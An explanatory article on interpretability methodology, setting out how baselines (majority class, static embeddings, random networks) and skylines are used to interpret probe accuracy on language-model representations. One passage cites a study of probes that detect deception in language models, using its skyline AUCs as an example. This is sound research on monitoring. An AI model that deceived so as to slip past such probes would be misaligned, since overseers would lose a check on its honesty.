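# Baselines and skylines for probing accuracy: static embeddings, random networks and upper reference scores

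## What a probe's accuracy can and cannot say on its own

A neural network that processes language turns each word into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes a new vector for that word at every layer. These vectors are called the network's representations. The numbers have no labels, so to find out whether they carry a linguistic property, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the vectors. The result is usually an accuracy, the share of test items the probe predicts correctly.

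A probe's accuracy is easy to obtain but hard to interpret. Much of a high score may come from imbalanced class frequencies or from word identity alone, and an untrained network may reach a good part of it too. Interpreting the score therefore requires comparing it with lower reference scores (baselines) and upper ones (skylines) on the same task.

Probing dates from about 2015. Belinkov (2022) reviewed its promises and shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers* and began its history with two papers from that year. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, predicted part of speech, case, tense and other grammatical features from the vectors of single words in seven languages. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, predicted facts about countries and cities, such as fertility rates. Both papers used static embeddings, which give a word the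 same vector in every sentence. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight probed the inner states of a translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned. Between 2016 and 2018 groups around Allyson Ettinger, Yossi Adi and Alexis Conneau probed sentence encoders, networks that compress a whole sentence into one vector. Many probes are still linear classifiers, although the networks they are applied to have become much larger.

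### A probing experiment, step by step

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probe two models from Pythia, a family of open language models, for part-of-speech tags at 19 points in training. The tags come from a collection of English texts in which every word is labeled with its part of speech.

1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay as they are, and nothing in the later steps changes them.
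2. Run the labelled sentences through it and store the vector that the chosen layer computes for each word, together with the word's tag. Wang and colleagues leave punctuation in the input but drop it from the probe's data; commas are easy to tag and would flatter the score.
3. Train the classifier on part of these pairs. Theirs computes p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b), where h is the word's vector and h̄ the average vector of the training set. The matrix W has one row of weights for each tag, and b adds a constant per tag. This gives every tag a score, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only W and b.
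4. Score the probe on held-out words, which played no part in its training.

Wang and colleagues repeat all this for every layer and training checkpoint, with three random seeds. They also subtract the score of a second probe trained on a control task with arbitrary labels, which measures how much a probe can memorise.

A linear probe of this sort is deliberately weak. Köhn proved that a linear classifier with one scoring function per class divides the vector space into convex regions, exactly one for each class. If such a probe scores high, most nouns lie in one region and most verbs in another, which is a fairly strong constraint on how the vectors are arranged. A more powerful probe could score high even if the vectors were arranged much less neatly.

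Belinkov puts the set-up into a notation that makes the moving parts visible. The original model f maps an input x to an output, and it learned to do so on an original dataset, D_O. Its representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, and researchers train and test it on a second dataset, D_P, which pairs inputs with values of z. The outcome is

PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P).

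In the Pythia case, f predicts the next token of a text, D_O is the text f was trained on, g is the softmax classifier, and D_P is the tagged English.

The formula has four arguments, but papers often discuss the result as though it depended only on f. Changing the probe alone can change the score, and so can using a larger or cleaner D_P, an effect that Belinkov found little studied. D_O matters when comparing two models, because they have usually learned from different data and a difference between their scores may not come from their architectures.

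Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low. That can only be judged against other scores for the same property on the same data; a score from another task doesn't help. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed wav2vec 2.0, a speech model. At the best layer for each property, the probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies of the separate classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.) Shen and colleagues decline to conclude from these scores that the model represents voices better than sounds, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in their baselines, so the scores are not on the same scale.

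### Class frequencies and the empty 90%

The simplest comparisons need no network. The chance score is the accuracy of guessing among the classes with equal probability, which is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. The majority-class score is the accuracy of always answering with the most frequent class in the probe's training data. The two scores are equal when all classes are equally common. Otherwise the majority-class score is higher, and it is the baseline a probe should exceed.

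If a test set contains 900 singular nouns and 100 plural ones, a classifier that always answers "singular" scores 90% without using the vectors or identifying a single plural. That score is 40 points above the 50% expected from a coin toss, but it only equals the majority-class baseline.

A probe that works can also score 90%. If it recognises 90 of the 100 plurals and 810 of the 900 singulars, it gets 900 nouns right, the same number as the constant answer. Plain accuracy cannot separate the two, but balanced accuracy can, since the probe scores 90% and the constant answer 50%. Matching the majority score therefore doesn't establish whether the vectors carry the property. With classes this uneven, it is better to use a different measure.

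Gupta and colleagues converted the entries of FreeBase, an online store of facts, into yes-or-no attributes of countries and cities, most of which are "no" for most places. On the cities, always giving the majority answer reached an accuracy of 0.97, and their trained model reached 0.99. They called the majority predictions useless, since the answer was "no" every time. On the countries, the majority answer scored 0.86 and the model 0.90, but this small gap hid most of what the vectors contributed. The difference was much larger in F-score, which combines how many of the true attributes a method finds with how many of its positive answers are correct. The majority answer had an F-score of 0.13 and the model 0.51.

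A probe can also learn class frequencies during training. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, therefore use two baselines: random answers on the test set, and a probe trained on random vectors, from which it can learn only the class proportions. They score both with AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Uninformative guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5 however uneven the classes are, and both baselines averaged about 0.5 over 50 runs.

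Baselines show a probe's failures as clearly as its successes. Klubička and Kelleher averaged the static embeddings of a sentence's words and probed the result for the tense of the main verb, with an AUC of 0.863. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the same averages scored 0.502, no better than random vectors. This is expected, because swapping two words doesn't change the average.

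### Matching the reference to the claim

The majority class is a weak baseline. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained a probe on layer 11 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, to identify which of ten emotions a short description expressed. The probe reached 63.6%, and because the emotions were equally frequent, chance was 10%. But a classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no neural network, reached 54.6%. The probe therefore beat chance by almost 54 points but beat the word counts by nine, or about 72 of the 800 test descriptions. The comparison with chance supports the claim that the layer carries information about emotion, but only the comparison with word counts bears on whether it carries more than the vocabulary reveals.

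A baseline is a lower reference score, from a simpler input or an untrained network, that the probe must beat to support a particular claim. A skyline is an upper reference score that estimates how well any person or system can predict the property. Belinkov lists three ways researchers have obtained a skyline: estimating human performance, quoting the best published system's score, or training a dedicated model to predict z directly from x, without frozen representations in between.

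Each of the usual claims has a reference that could sink it.

| Claim about the representations | Reference | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| They hold more than class frequencies | Majority class | Always giving the commonest label scores as high |
| They hold more than word identity | Static embeddings | A probe on one fixed vector per word scores as high |
| The network learned this in training | Random network | A probe on the same architecture with random weights scores as high |
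| They hold nearly all there is to find | Skyline | A person or a purpose-built system scores well above the probe |

A probe can beat one baseline and fail to beat another. Shen and colleagues describe a hypothetical probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the probe may have identified the word and inferred the category from that. Comparing the probe with a static embedding would expose this, but comparing it with the majority class would not. A comparison with a random network is just as necessary, because in several studies cited by Belinkov, probes decoded a significant amount of information from networks with random features.

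Whether a reference score is a baseline or an upper bound depends on the probe it is compared with. Köhn gave each word its most frequent label in the training data and reported the accuracy as an approximate upper bound. This works for static embeddings because they are identical in every sentence, so a probe must give "put" the same tense everywhere and can do no better than choosing the most common one. Language models compute vectors that depend on the sentence, so a probe on those vectors can exceed this score, which then serves as a baseline.

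*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests probes for deception in language models. Its skylines are probes trained on data from the same dataset as the test items, and they reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Such a skyline is a ceiling for a probe with ideal training data. It would not reveal information that a human reader would catch but the representations lack.

### Encoded does not mean used

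In every comparison in the table, a high accuracy shows that the property is encoded, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the vectors. It does not show whether the network uses the property when it produces its output, because researchers train the probe after the network has finished learning and score it without using that output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed that probes can learn to predict a property from a network's representations even when the property is useless for the network's task. They trained the networks on data in which every example had the same value for that property. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case where the information would have been useful. On trials where a language model gave a wrong answer, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

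To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers have to change the representation and watch the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with small networks trained to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could decode the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. Yet on the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not lower accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Further interventions indicated that the depth directions help to compute where the attention goes, so it is safer to describe them as "not necessary" than as unused. These networks have two layers and one attention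 head each, so the result may not carry over to large models.

Evidence from a larger model supports the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the model's vectors into separate features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe.

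Some probes do find information that the model uses. In one example from Belinkov's review, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust a language model's internal states and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. But Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech and found that removing a property that a probe predicts accurately does not necessarily hurt the model much. Whether a model uses what a probe finds varies by property and by network, and the probe's accuracy does not predict the answer for a new case.

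Low accuracy doesn't prove that the probed vectors are irrelevant to the network's output either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from certain middle-layer vectors, but transplanting those vectors from one image's computation into another's changed the network's answer.

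## Building a static-embedding baseline and measuring the gain over it

A probe can tag most words correctly just by identifying them, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A word-level baseline measures how accurate a probe is on a given task when given each word without its sentence. The gain over this baseline is the part of the original probe's score that may come from context.

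Large language models also need a static-embedding baseline, because a probe on a late layer can still use the identity of the word itself. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the input token from each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search. The token was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest to recover around the middle of the network. It then became somewhat easier to recover before a final decline near the output.

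### Four ways to keep the word and drop the sentence

The simplest baseline is a lookup table like Köhn's, which gives each word its most frequent label in the probe's training data. A word not in that data gets the most common label overall. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) describe such a table as a probe with no learned parameters, for tasks where every word has a single label. The table controls only for word identity, so "walk" and "walked" are unrelated entries. A probe that beats it may have used context, or it may have used similarities between words to label words missing from the table.

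A random-vector baseline gives the probe the same information as the lookup table, which is the identity of each word. The researcher draws one random vector per word in the vocabulary, keeps it fixed, and trains the usual classifier on these vectors. This holds the classifier, vector size and training procedure constant, as well as word identity. If the random vectors score below the lookup table, the gap shows roughly how much of the vocabulary the probe fails to memorise.

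Pretrained static embeddings such as GloVe and fastText add information about how words are used. They place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so a probe can label words that were missing from its training data. fastText also uses pieces of words, which helps with rare words that have familiar endings. But these embeddings are trained on different text from the model, so the model's gain over them may partly reflect that difference.

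Using the model's own embedding layer as the baseline avoids this problem. A transformer language model starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token in a table. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this vector the static embedding, as opposed to the contextualised embedding that later layers compute. Both come from the same training data and vocabulary, so a probe on the static embeddings differs from a probe on a later layer only in the processing between them.

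An embedding-layer baseline that uses only the last token can be too low, because a token is often just a fragment of a word. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, probed Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B for the death years of historical figures, using the vector at the last token of each name. Pythia's tokenizer split 97% of the names in the study into several tokens, so at the embedding layer that vector represents only the final fragment. In Llama-2-7B, a probe on the last token's embedding reached an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) of 0.31. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in the name raised this to 0.52. The probe on a later layer reached 0.78, a gain of 0.47 over the last-token baseline but only 0.26 over the whole-name baseline.

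### How the word-level baselines compare

Pimentel and colleagues trained probes on several of these inputs and on vectors from multilingual BERT, a transformer trained on text in many languages. One task was part of speech. The other was the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object, for which the probe received both words' vectors. These are the accuracies for English:

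| Input to the probe | Part of speech | Grammatical relation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random vector per word | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Vector per word, learned with the probe | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| fastText | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.91 |

On parts of speech, BERT outperforms the random vectors by 12 points, but fastText also outperforms them by 7. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the random vectors lag because the probe can only guess when a word never occurred in training. Comparing BERT with random vectors alone would therefore attribute to context a gain that comes largely from better handling of unseen words. Grammatical relations depend more on the sentence, and on that task BERT outperforms the random vectors by 23 points and fastText by 13.

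The ranking of the baselines can change with the task. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, probed 40,833 film reviews for 24 features of their argumentative structure. An automatic parser had divided each review into short units and joined them in a tree by relations such as contrast or cause. The features were the number of relations of each kind, the depth of the tree and the length of the units. The score was an average squared error, so lower is better:

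| Input to the probe | All features | Unit lengths | Relation counts | Tree shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.689 |
| GloVe | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| Random vector per word | 0.724 | 0.737 | 0.708 | 0.703 |

Over all features, GloVe scores higher than the random vectors, as expected, but on relation counts it scores lower. The differences are small and the table gives no margins of error, so this is little evidence about GloVe itself. It does show that researchers can't assume a pretrained embedding is the stronger baseline.

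Zhu and colleagues also tested a random guesser, which predicts the average of each feature plus a little noise. Its reported errors range from 3.1 to 6,799. But the researchers had rescaled every feature to a variance of one, and on that scale always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. The guesser's errors therefore seem to be on the features' original scale, so they probably aren't comparable with the errors in the table.

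If the table's figures are on the rescaled features, the right comparison is with 1. Random vectors then remove about 28% of the error, and fastText removes about 30%. Random vectors can do this because the probe adds up contributions from every word in a review, so the total reflects the review's length even when the vectors are meaningless, and longer reviews tend to contain more relations and deeper trees.

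Missing words can distort any of these comparisons. GloVe has a fixed vocabulary, and *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) left an item out of a comparison when the baseline had no vector for it. The model must then be tested on the same reduced set. Barenholtz compared all representations only on names that GloVe covered. Barenholtz also compressed Llama-2-7B's vectors to 300 dimensions, the length of the static ones, to check whether their greater length gave the model an advantage. R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86.

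Researchers can also build a static baseline from the model itself by removing the context. The same 2025 study averaged BERT's vectors for each word over all its occurrences in a large corpus, giving one vector per word type. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) placed each word in the same fixed prompt. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) fed its model single words instead of sentences. These baselines are closer to the model than GloVe is, but they remove only the sentence context, because the model's upper layers still process the word.

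### Edge probing: a baseline for every encoder

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) applied the same design to four encoders. CoVe came from a translation system, ELMo was a recurrent language model, and GPT and BERT were early transformers. The lexical baseline for each encoder was the same probe trained on the context-free vectors closest to that encoder. These were GloVe vectors for CoVe, the output of a first layer that reads a word's letters for ELMo, and word-piece embeddings for GPT and BERT.

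Edge probing puts many linguistic tasks into one format. The researcher marks one or two spans in a sentence, and the probe predicts a label for the span or for the link between the two. For "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John", the correct label identifies Mary as the one who pushes. The probe reduces each vector to 256 dimensions, combines the vectors inside each span into one, and passes the result through a small two-layer network. Because it reads only the vectors inside the marked spans, it can get information about the rest of the sentence only if those vectors are contextual. The lexical baseline's vectors contain no such information.

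These are the F1 results for ELMo, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that ELMo removes, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Task | Lexical baseline | ELMo | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
| Constituents (type of phrase) | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% |
| Dependencies (grammatical relation) | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% |
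| Entities (person, place and so on) | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 74.1 | 90.1 | 16.0 | 62% |
| Coreference (do two phrases name the same thing?) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% |
| SPR1 (finer properties of participants) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% |
| SPR2 (the same, on web text) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Winograd coreference (ambiguous pronouns) | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | −2% |
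| Relations (such as cause and effect) | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |

The 95% margins are about ±3 points for Winograd, ±1 for the two SPR sets and at most ±0.5 elsewhere. The gain on SPR2 and the loss on Winograd are therefore too small to interpret. Even a larger loss would not mean that ELMo had discarded information, because its vectors here are a weighted mix of all its layers, including the lexical one.

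Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mainly with syntax and much less with meaning. Their results on semantic role labeling support this. ELMo scored 19.0 points above the lexical baseline on core roles, which follow syntax closely, and 8.8 points above it on other roles, such as purpose or cause. The baseline itself scored about the same on both.

Relation classification calls for semantic reasoning, yet it shows the largest gain. But a word such as "caused" outside the marked spans often reveals the relation. When Tenney and colleagues added the sentence's other words to the baseline, without their order, it recovered more than 70% of ELMo's lead. A baseline restricted to the marked spans was therefore too weak to support a claim about reasoning.

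### Points gained and errors removed

The last two columns of the table rank the tasks differently. ELMo gains 22.1 points on relations and only 6.3 on parts of speech, but it removes a larger share of the errors on parts of speech. The lexical baseline scored 90.4 there, which left at most 9.6 points to gain. Relative error reduction takes this into account. For a baseline score b and a probe score s,

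relative error reduction = (s − b) / (100 − b).

The relative gain is 6.3 / 9.6, or 66%, for parts of speech and 22.1 / 44.3, or 50%, for relations. The gain in points measures the additional correct items as a share of all items, while the relative gain measures them as a share of the items the baseline missed. The relative gain is usually fairer for comparing tasks with very different baselines.

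The percentage can also make small changes near the top of the scale look large, because going from 98 to 99 removes half the errors, just as going from 50 to 75 does. The formula also assumes that 100 is attainable. If mistakes in the labels capped the part-of-speech score at 98, ELMo would have covered 6.3 of the 7.6 available points, or 83%. With F1, the distance to 100 is only a proxy for an error count. It is best to report the baseline, the probe's score and the gain in points beside the percentage.

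### How much of the gain comes from the neighbours

A lexical baseline removes all context, so a gain over it cannot show whether the encoder uses the whole sentence or only the next word. To separate these possibilities, Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline a convolution, a small trainable layer that slides along the sentence and combines the static vectors in a window. With one neighbour on each side, it closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, averaged over the tasks. With two, it closed 79%.

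The wider window matched ELMo on constituents and came close on parts of speech, dependencies and core semantic roles. It fell further behind on coreference, SPR and the remaining semantic roles, so ELMo's smaller gains on those tasks come more from distant words. On dependencies, ELMo lost only 7 points as the number of words between a word and the one it depends on rose from none to eight, while the convolutions' scores fell quickly.

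The 72% figure shows that nearby words are enough for most of the gain, but ELMo may have reached the same answers in another way. The convolution learns how to use neighbouring words from each task's labels, whereas ELMo's weights are frozen and were learned by predicting words. Some of the gain does not depend on training, since an ELMo with random weights above its lexical layer also beat the lexical baseline.

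### The same encoder against different baselines

Averaged over the tasks, ELMo and CoVe gain almost the same amount over their own lexical layers. It would be easy to conclude that they make equally good use of context and are about equally good encoders. The full scores show otherwise:

| Encoder | Own lexical layer | Full encoder | Gain over own layer | Gain over GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 69.1 | 78.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
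| ELMo | 75.4 | 84.4 | 9.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT | 73.0 | 84.4 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| BERT-large | 75.2 | 87.3 | 12.1 | 18.2 |

CoVe's lexical layer consists of GloVe vectors, so its score of 69.1 is also the GloVe baseline for the other models. ELMo beats CoVe by 6.3 points both overall and at the lexical layer. Its advantage is therefore present before it uses any context, probably in part because its lexical layer is computed from spelling and can capture word endings. GPT matches ELMo's overall score, but its lexical layer scores lower, so its gain is larger even though its final vectors are no better.

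Comparing against the encoder's own embedding layer measures what the later layers add, so this is the baseline to use for claims about context. Comparing against GloVe measures the benefit of using the whole encoder in place of an off-the-shelf word vector, including any improvement in the word vectors themselves. For ranking encoders, it is better to use one shared baseline or simply the full scores.

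Barenholtz found larger differences when probing for facts about the world. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that probes on Llama-2 predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, which they took as evidence against the view that the model learns only superficial statistics. Barenholtz repeated the probing on the same names with several static vectors, two of them from Wikipedia2Vec. One is the average of the ordinary word vectors for the words in the name, and the other represents a single Wikipedia article, and so one particular place or person.

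| Input to the probe | Latitude (R²) | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.82 |

On latitude, Llama-2-7B leads GloVe by 0.41 and the article vectors by 0.10. On year of death, its lead over the article vectors almost disappears. The article vectors have an unfair advantage because each is already matched to the right entity, while a language model must identify the entity from its name alone. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset's entities. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed word associations can carry this much information, not as a fair competitor to the models.

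The measured gain also depends on the choice of score. The article vectors match Pythia's R² on latitude, but their median error in location is 2,448 km, compared with 1,192 km for Pythia. Static vectors put most places in roughly the right part of the world, but the language models locate them more precisely.

A weak baseline can also lead researchers to underestimate the role of vocabulary. In one study that Barenholtz re-examined, a direction in the vectors of 25 language models separated descriptions of pain from control sentences, with AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00. An independent review tried keyword baselines, got at most 0.73 and concluded that the separation was not lexical. Averaged static embeddings reached 0.85 to 0.88, about halfway between the keyword baselines and the models. Unlike a keyword list, static embeddings also capture words that tend to occur near the listed ones. Even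 in stories whose author had to avoid naming the emotion, static embeddings picked the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion.

### The gain in bits

Pimentel and colleagues express the gain as information. Let T be the label and R the contextual vector. The entropy H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t) measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before anyone has seen the vector. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and the difference is the mutual information:

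I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The baseline enters as a control function c, which can be any function of R. For a word-level baseline, c works out from the contextual vector which word it belongs to and then returns that word's static embedding. Since c(R) depends only on R, it cannot hold more information about the label than R does, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. The gain is

G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R),

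and it is never negative.

The true probabilities are unknown, so researchers estimate each remaining uncertainty with a probe, averaging −log₂ q over the test words, where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. This average, the cross-entropy, overstates the true uncertainty by the amount the probe falls short of the best possible prediction. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, even a complex one, contrary to the usual preference for weak probes.

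For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The fastText probe left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.23, so the estimated gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). For grammatical relations, the gain was 0.55 bits, or 12.2%, the largest over fastText in any of the eleven languages. By this measure, BERT's vectors contain little more information about these properties than a good word vector does.

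In six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech ranged from about zero to clearly negative. In Turkish, fastText left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.36, a gain of −0.13. The true gain cannot be negative, so the negative estimates must be wrong. The error equals the shortfall of the probe on R minus that of the probe on c(R), and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that it is small only when both probes fit about equally well. With limited training data, the probe on BERT's vectors evidently fitted worse. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when some layers of GPT-2 and two other models scored worse than random vectors. They concluded that the probe had failed to detect the features, since a model's capacity for rhetoric cannot be negative.

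Pimentel and colleagues then used the data-processing inequality to question probing itself. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, so the vectors cannot hold more information about the label T than S does. If BERT also never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions, S can be recovered from the vectors, so they cannot hold less information either. The two amounts are then equal: I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S)).

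The argument holds for any encoder that gives different inputs different representations. With perfect probes, the gain over word identity would be the information that the sentence adds to the word. This is a property of the language, so it is the same for every such encoder. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder may still make information easier to extract, but they leave it to others to define "easier".

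### Giving the probe both inputs

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the inequality but deny that it makes probing pointless. An encrypted document holds exactly as much information about its topic as the plain text, yet a reader without the key can use only the plain text. They therefore count only the information that a chosen family of classifiers V, for example all linear ones, can use. The remaining uncertainty about a property Y, given a representation R, becomes

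H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[R](Y) that any classifier f in V can reach.

Under this definition, processing can add information, as decryption does, so BERT can hold more usable information about syntax than the raw sentence. However, every result depends on V, so a gain measured with linear probes may not hold for deeper ones.

Hewitt and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual subtraction. Write φ(X) for the contextual representation and B for the baseline. The ordinary gain is

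Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B).

Suppose that 90 of 100 test words carry their usual tag and 10 do not. A word-level baseline gets the 90 right. A probe on a representation that encodes only the tags of the 10 exceptions gets those 10 right and perhaps 20 more by guessing. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's gives 30 − 90 = −60, even though the representation encodes exactly the tags the baseline gets wrong.

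Conditional probing gives the probe both inputs at once:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The brackets join the two vectors end to end, and the zeros keep the input the same length when φ(X) is absent. In the example, the joint probe can reach 100, a conditional gain of +10. A representation no longer loses points for lacking information the baseline already supplies.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the two measures on ELMo's two contextual layers, with ELMo's own embedding layer as the baseline and linear probes throughout. The gains are in bits:

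| Property | Ordinary gain, layer 1 | Ordinary gain, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On parts of speech, the ordinary gain dropped by 0.04 bits from the first layer to the second, but the conditional gain dropped by only 0.02. About half of the apparent decline occurred because the second layer retained less information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, the ordinary gain suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information missing from the embedding layer persists into much deeper layers, and that mainly the word-level information fades. For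 named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa, the two measures showed the same pattern.

In the sentiment row, the conditional gain at layer 1 is 0.01 bits smaller than the ordinary gain. In theory it can never be smaller, because an extra input cannot hurt the best classifier in the family. The estimates are therefore not precise enough for differences of that size to mean much.

The correction matters most when comparing layers. Rizwan and colleagues found that the input token is hardest to recover in the middle layers of large models, so a dip in the ordinary gain there may reflect weaker information about the token rather than a loss of contextual information. To test whether the correction is necessary, one can add the static vectors to the model's and see whether the score rises. When Barenholtz did this for places and historical figures, R² rose by at most 0.01. The models' vectors already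 contained nearly everything a linear probe could get from the static ones, so plain subtraction was good enough for those properties.

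## Building a random-network baseline, and why random networks score well

A contextual representation can score higher than a static embedding without reflecting anything the network learned about context. It only has to contain some trace of the surrounding words, and any network that mixes the vectors of a sentence leaves such traces, even with random weights. Researchers build a random-network baseline to find out how much of a score depends on training. They give the same architecture random weights, run the same sentences through it and train the same kind of probe on the resulting vectors.

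A random-network baseline can score close to the trained network. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that a probe on an untrained network tagged 93.7% of English words with the right part of speech, only 2.7 percentage points less than a probe on a trained language model. Knowing how the random network reaches its score helps in judging whether such a small gap means that training hardly matters.

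### Choosing what to randomise

A "random network" can have some or all of its weights randomised, and each version tests a different claim.

| Random part | Part that stays trained | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, including the word embeddings | None | Does the score depend on training at all? |
| All layers above the embeddings | Word embeddings | Did those layers learn something that raises the score? |
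| The same layers, using orthonormal matrices | Word embeddings | Does the learned mixing of words beat a random mixing that distorts the vectors very little? |
| One block of layers | Everything else | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |

Randomising the whole network also removes the similarities between word vectors, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "of". If the trained network beats this baseline, its lead comes from training, but possibly only from training the embeddings.

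A random baseline that keeps the trained embeddings tests only the layers above them. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) randomises only the weights inside the transformer blocks and keeps the trained input embedding and final normalisation step. This is usually the better baseline for a claim about context, because the trained and randomised networks start from the same word vectors.

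Tenney and colleagues also kept ELMo's trained lexical layer but filled the layers above it with random orthonormal matrices. Multiplying by a square orthonormal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. An ordinary random matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, and after several layers the shrunken directions may be hard for a probe to use.

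*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists further options, including resetting a single block. If the probe reads a later layer, the trained blocks in between receive input unlike their input during training, so a lower score may partly reflect that disruption.

Another option is to rotate the finished vectors at random. This can test claims about individual coordinates, but it is no use for testing the accuracy of a linear probe, because retraining the probe undoes the rotation. If a weight matrix W gives a vector h certain scores, then WQᵀ gives the rotated vector Qh the same scores.

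The size of the random weights matters too. A transformer block adds its output to the vector it receives, so small weights leave the word's own embedding almost unchanged. With larger weights, the added output can obscure the embedding. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* therefore varies the scale of the weights, drawing them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In a widely used software library, the default for the paper's architectures is σ = 0.02.

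Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared two ways of setting the scale of random weights in Pythia models. One used the published weights from before the first training step, and the other replaced each trained matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The networks with matched variance resembled the trained ones more closely on their measures, which did not include probe accuracy. They suspect that weights differ greatly in size before and after training. If so, a baseline that uses the initial weights reflects the change in scale as well as the loss of what the network learned.

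Everything else in the comparison should stay the same, including the tokenizer, the sentences, the layer and the probe's training data. The probe has to be retrained on the random network, with as much tuning as the probe on the trained network received. Using several random draws is best, since a single draw may score unusually well or badly.

### How random layers preserve information about nearby words

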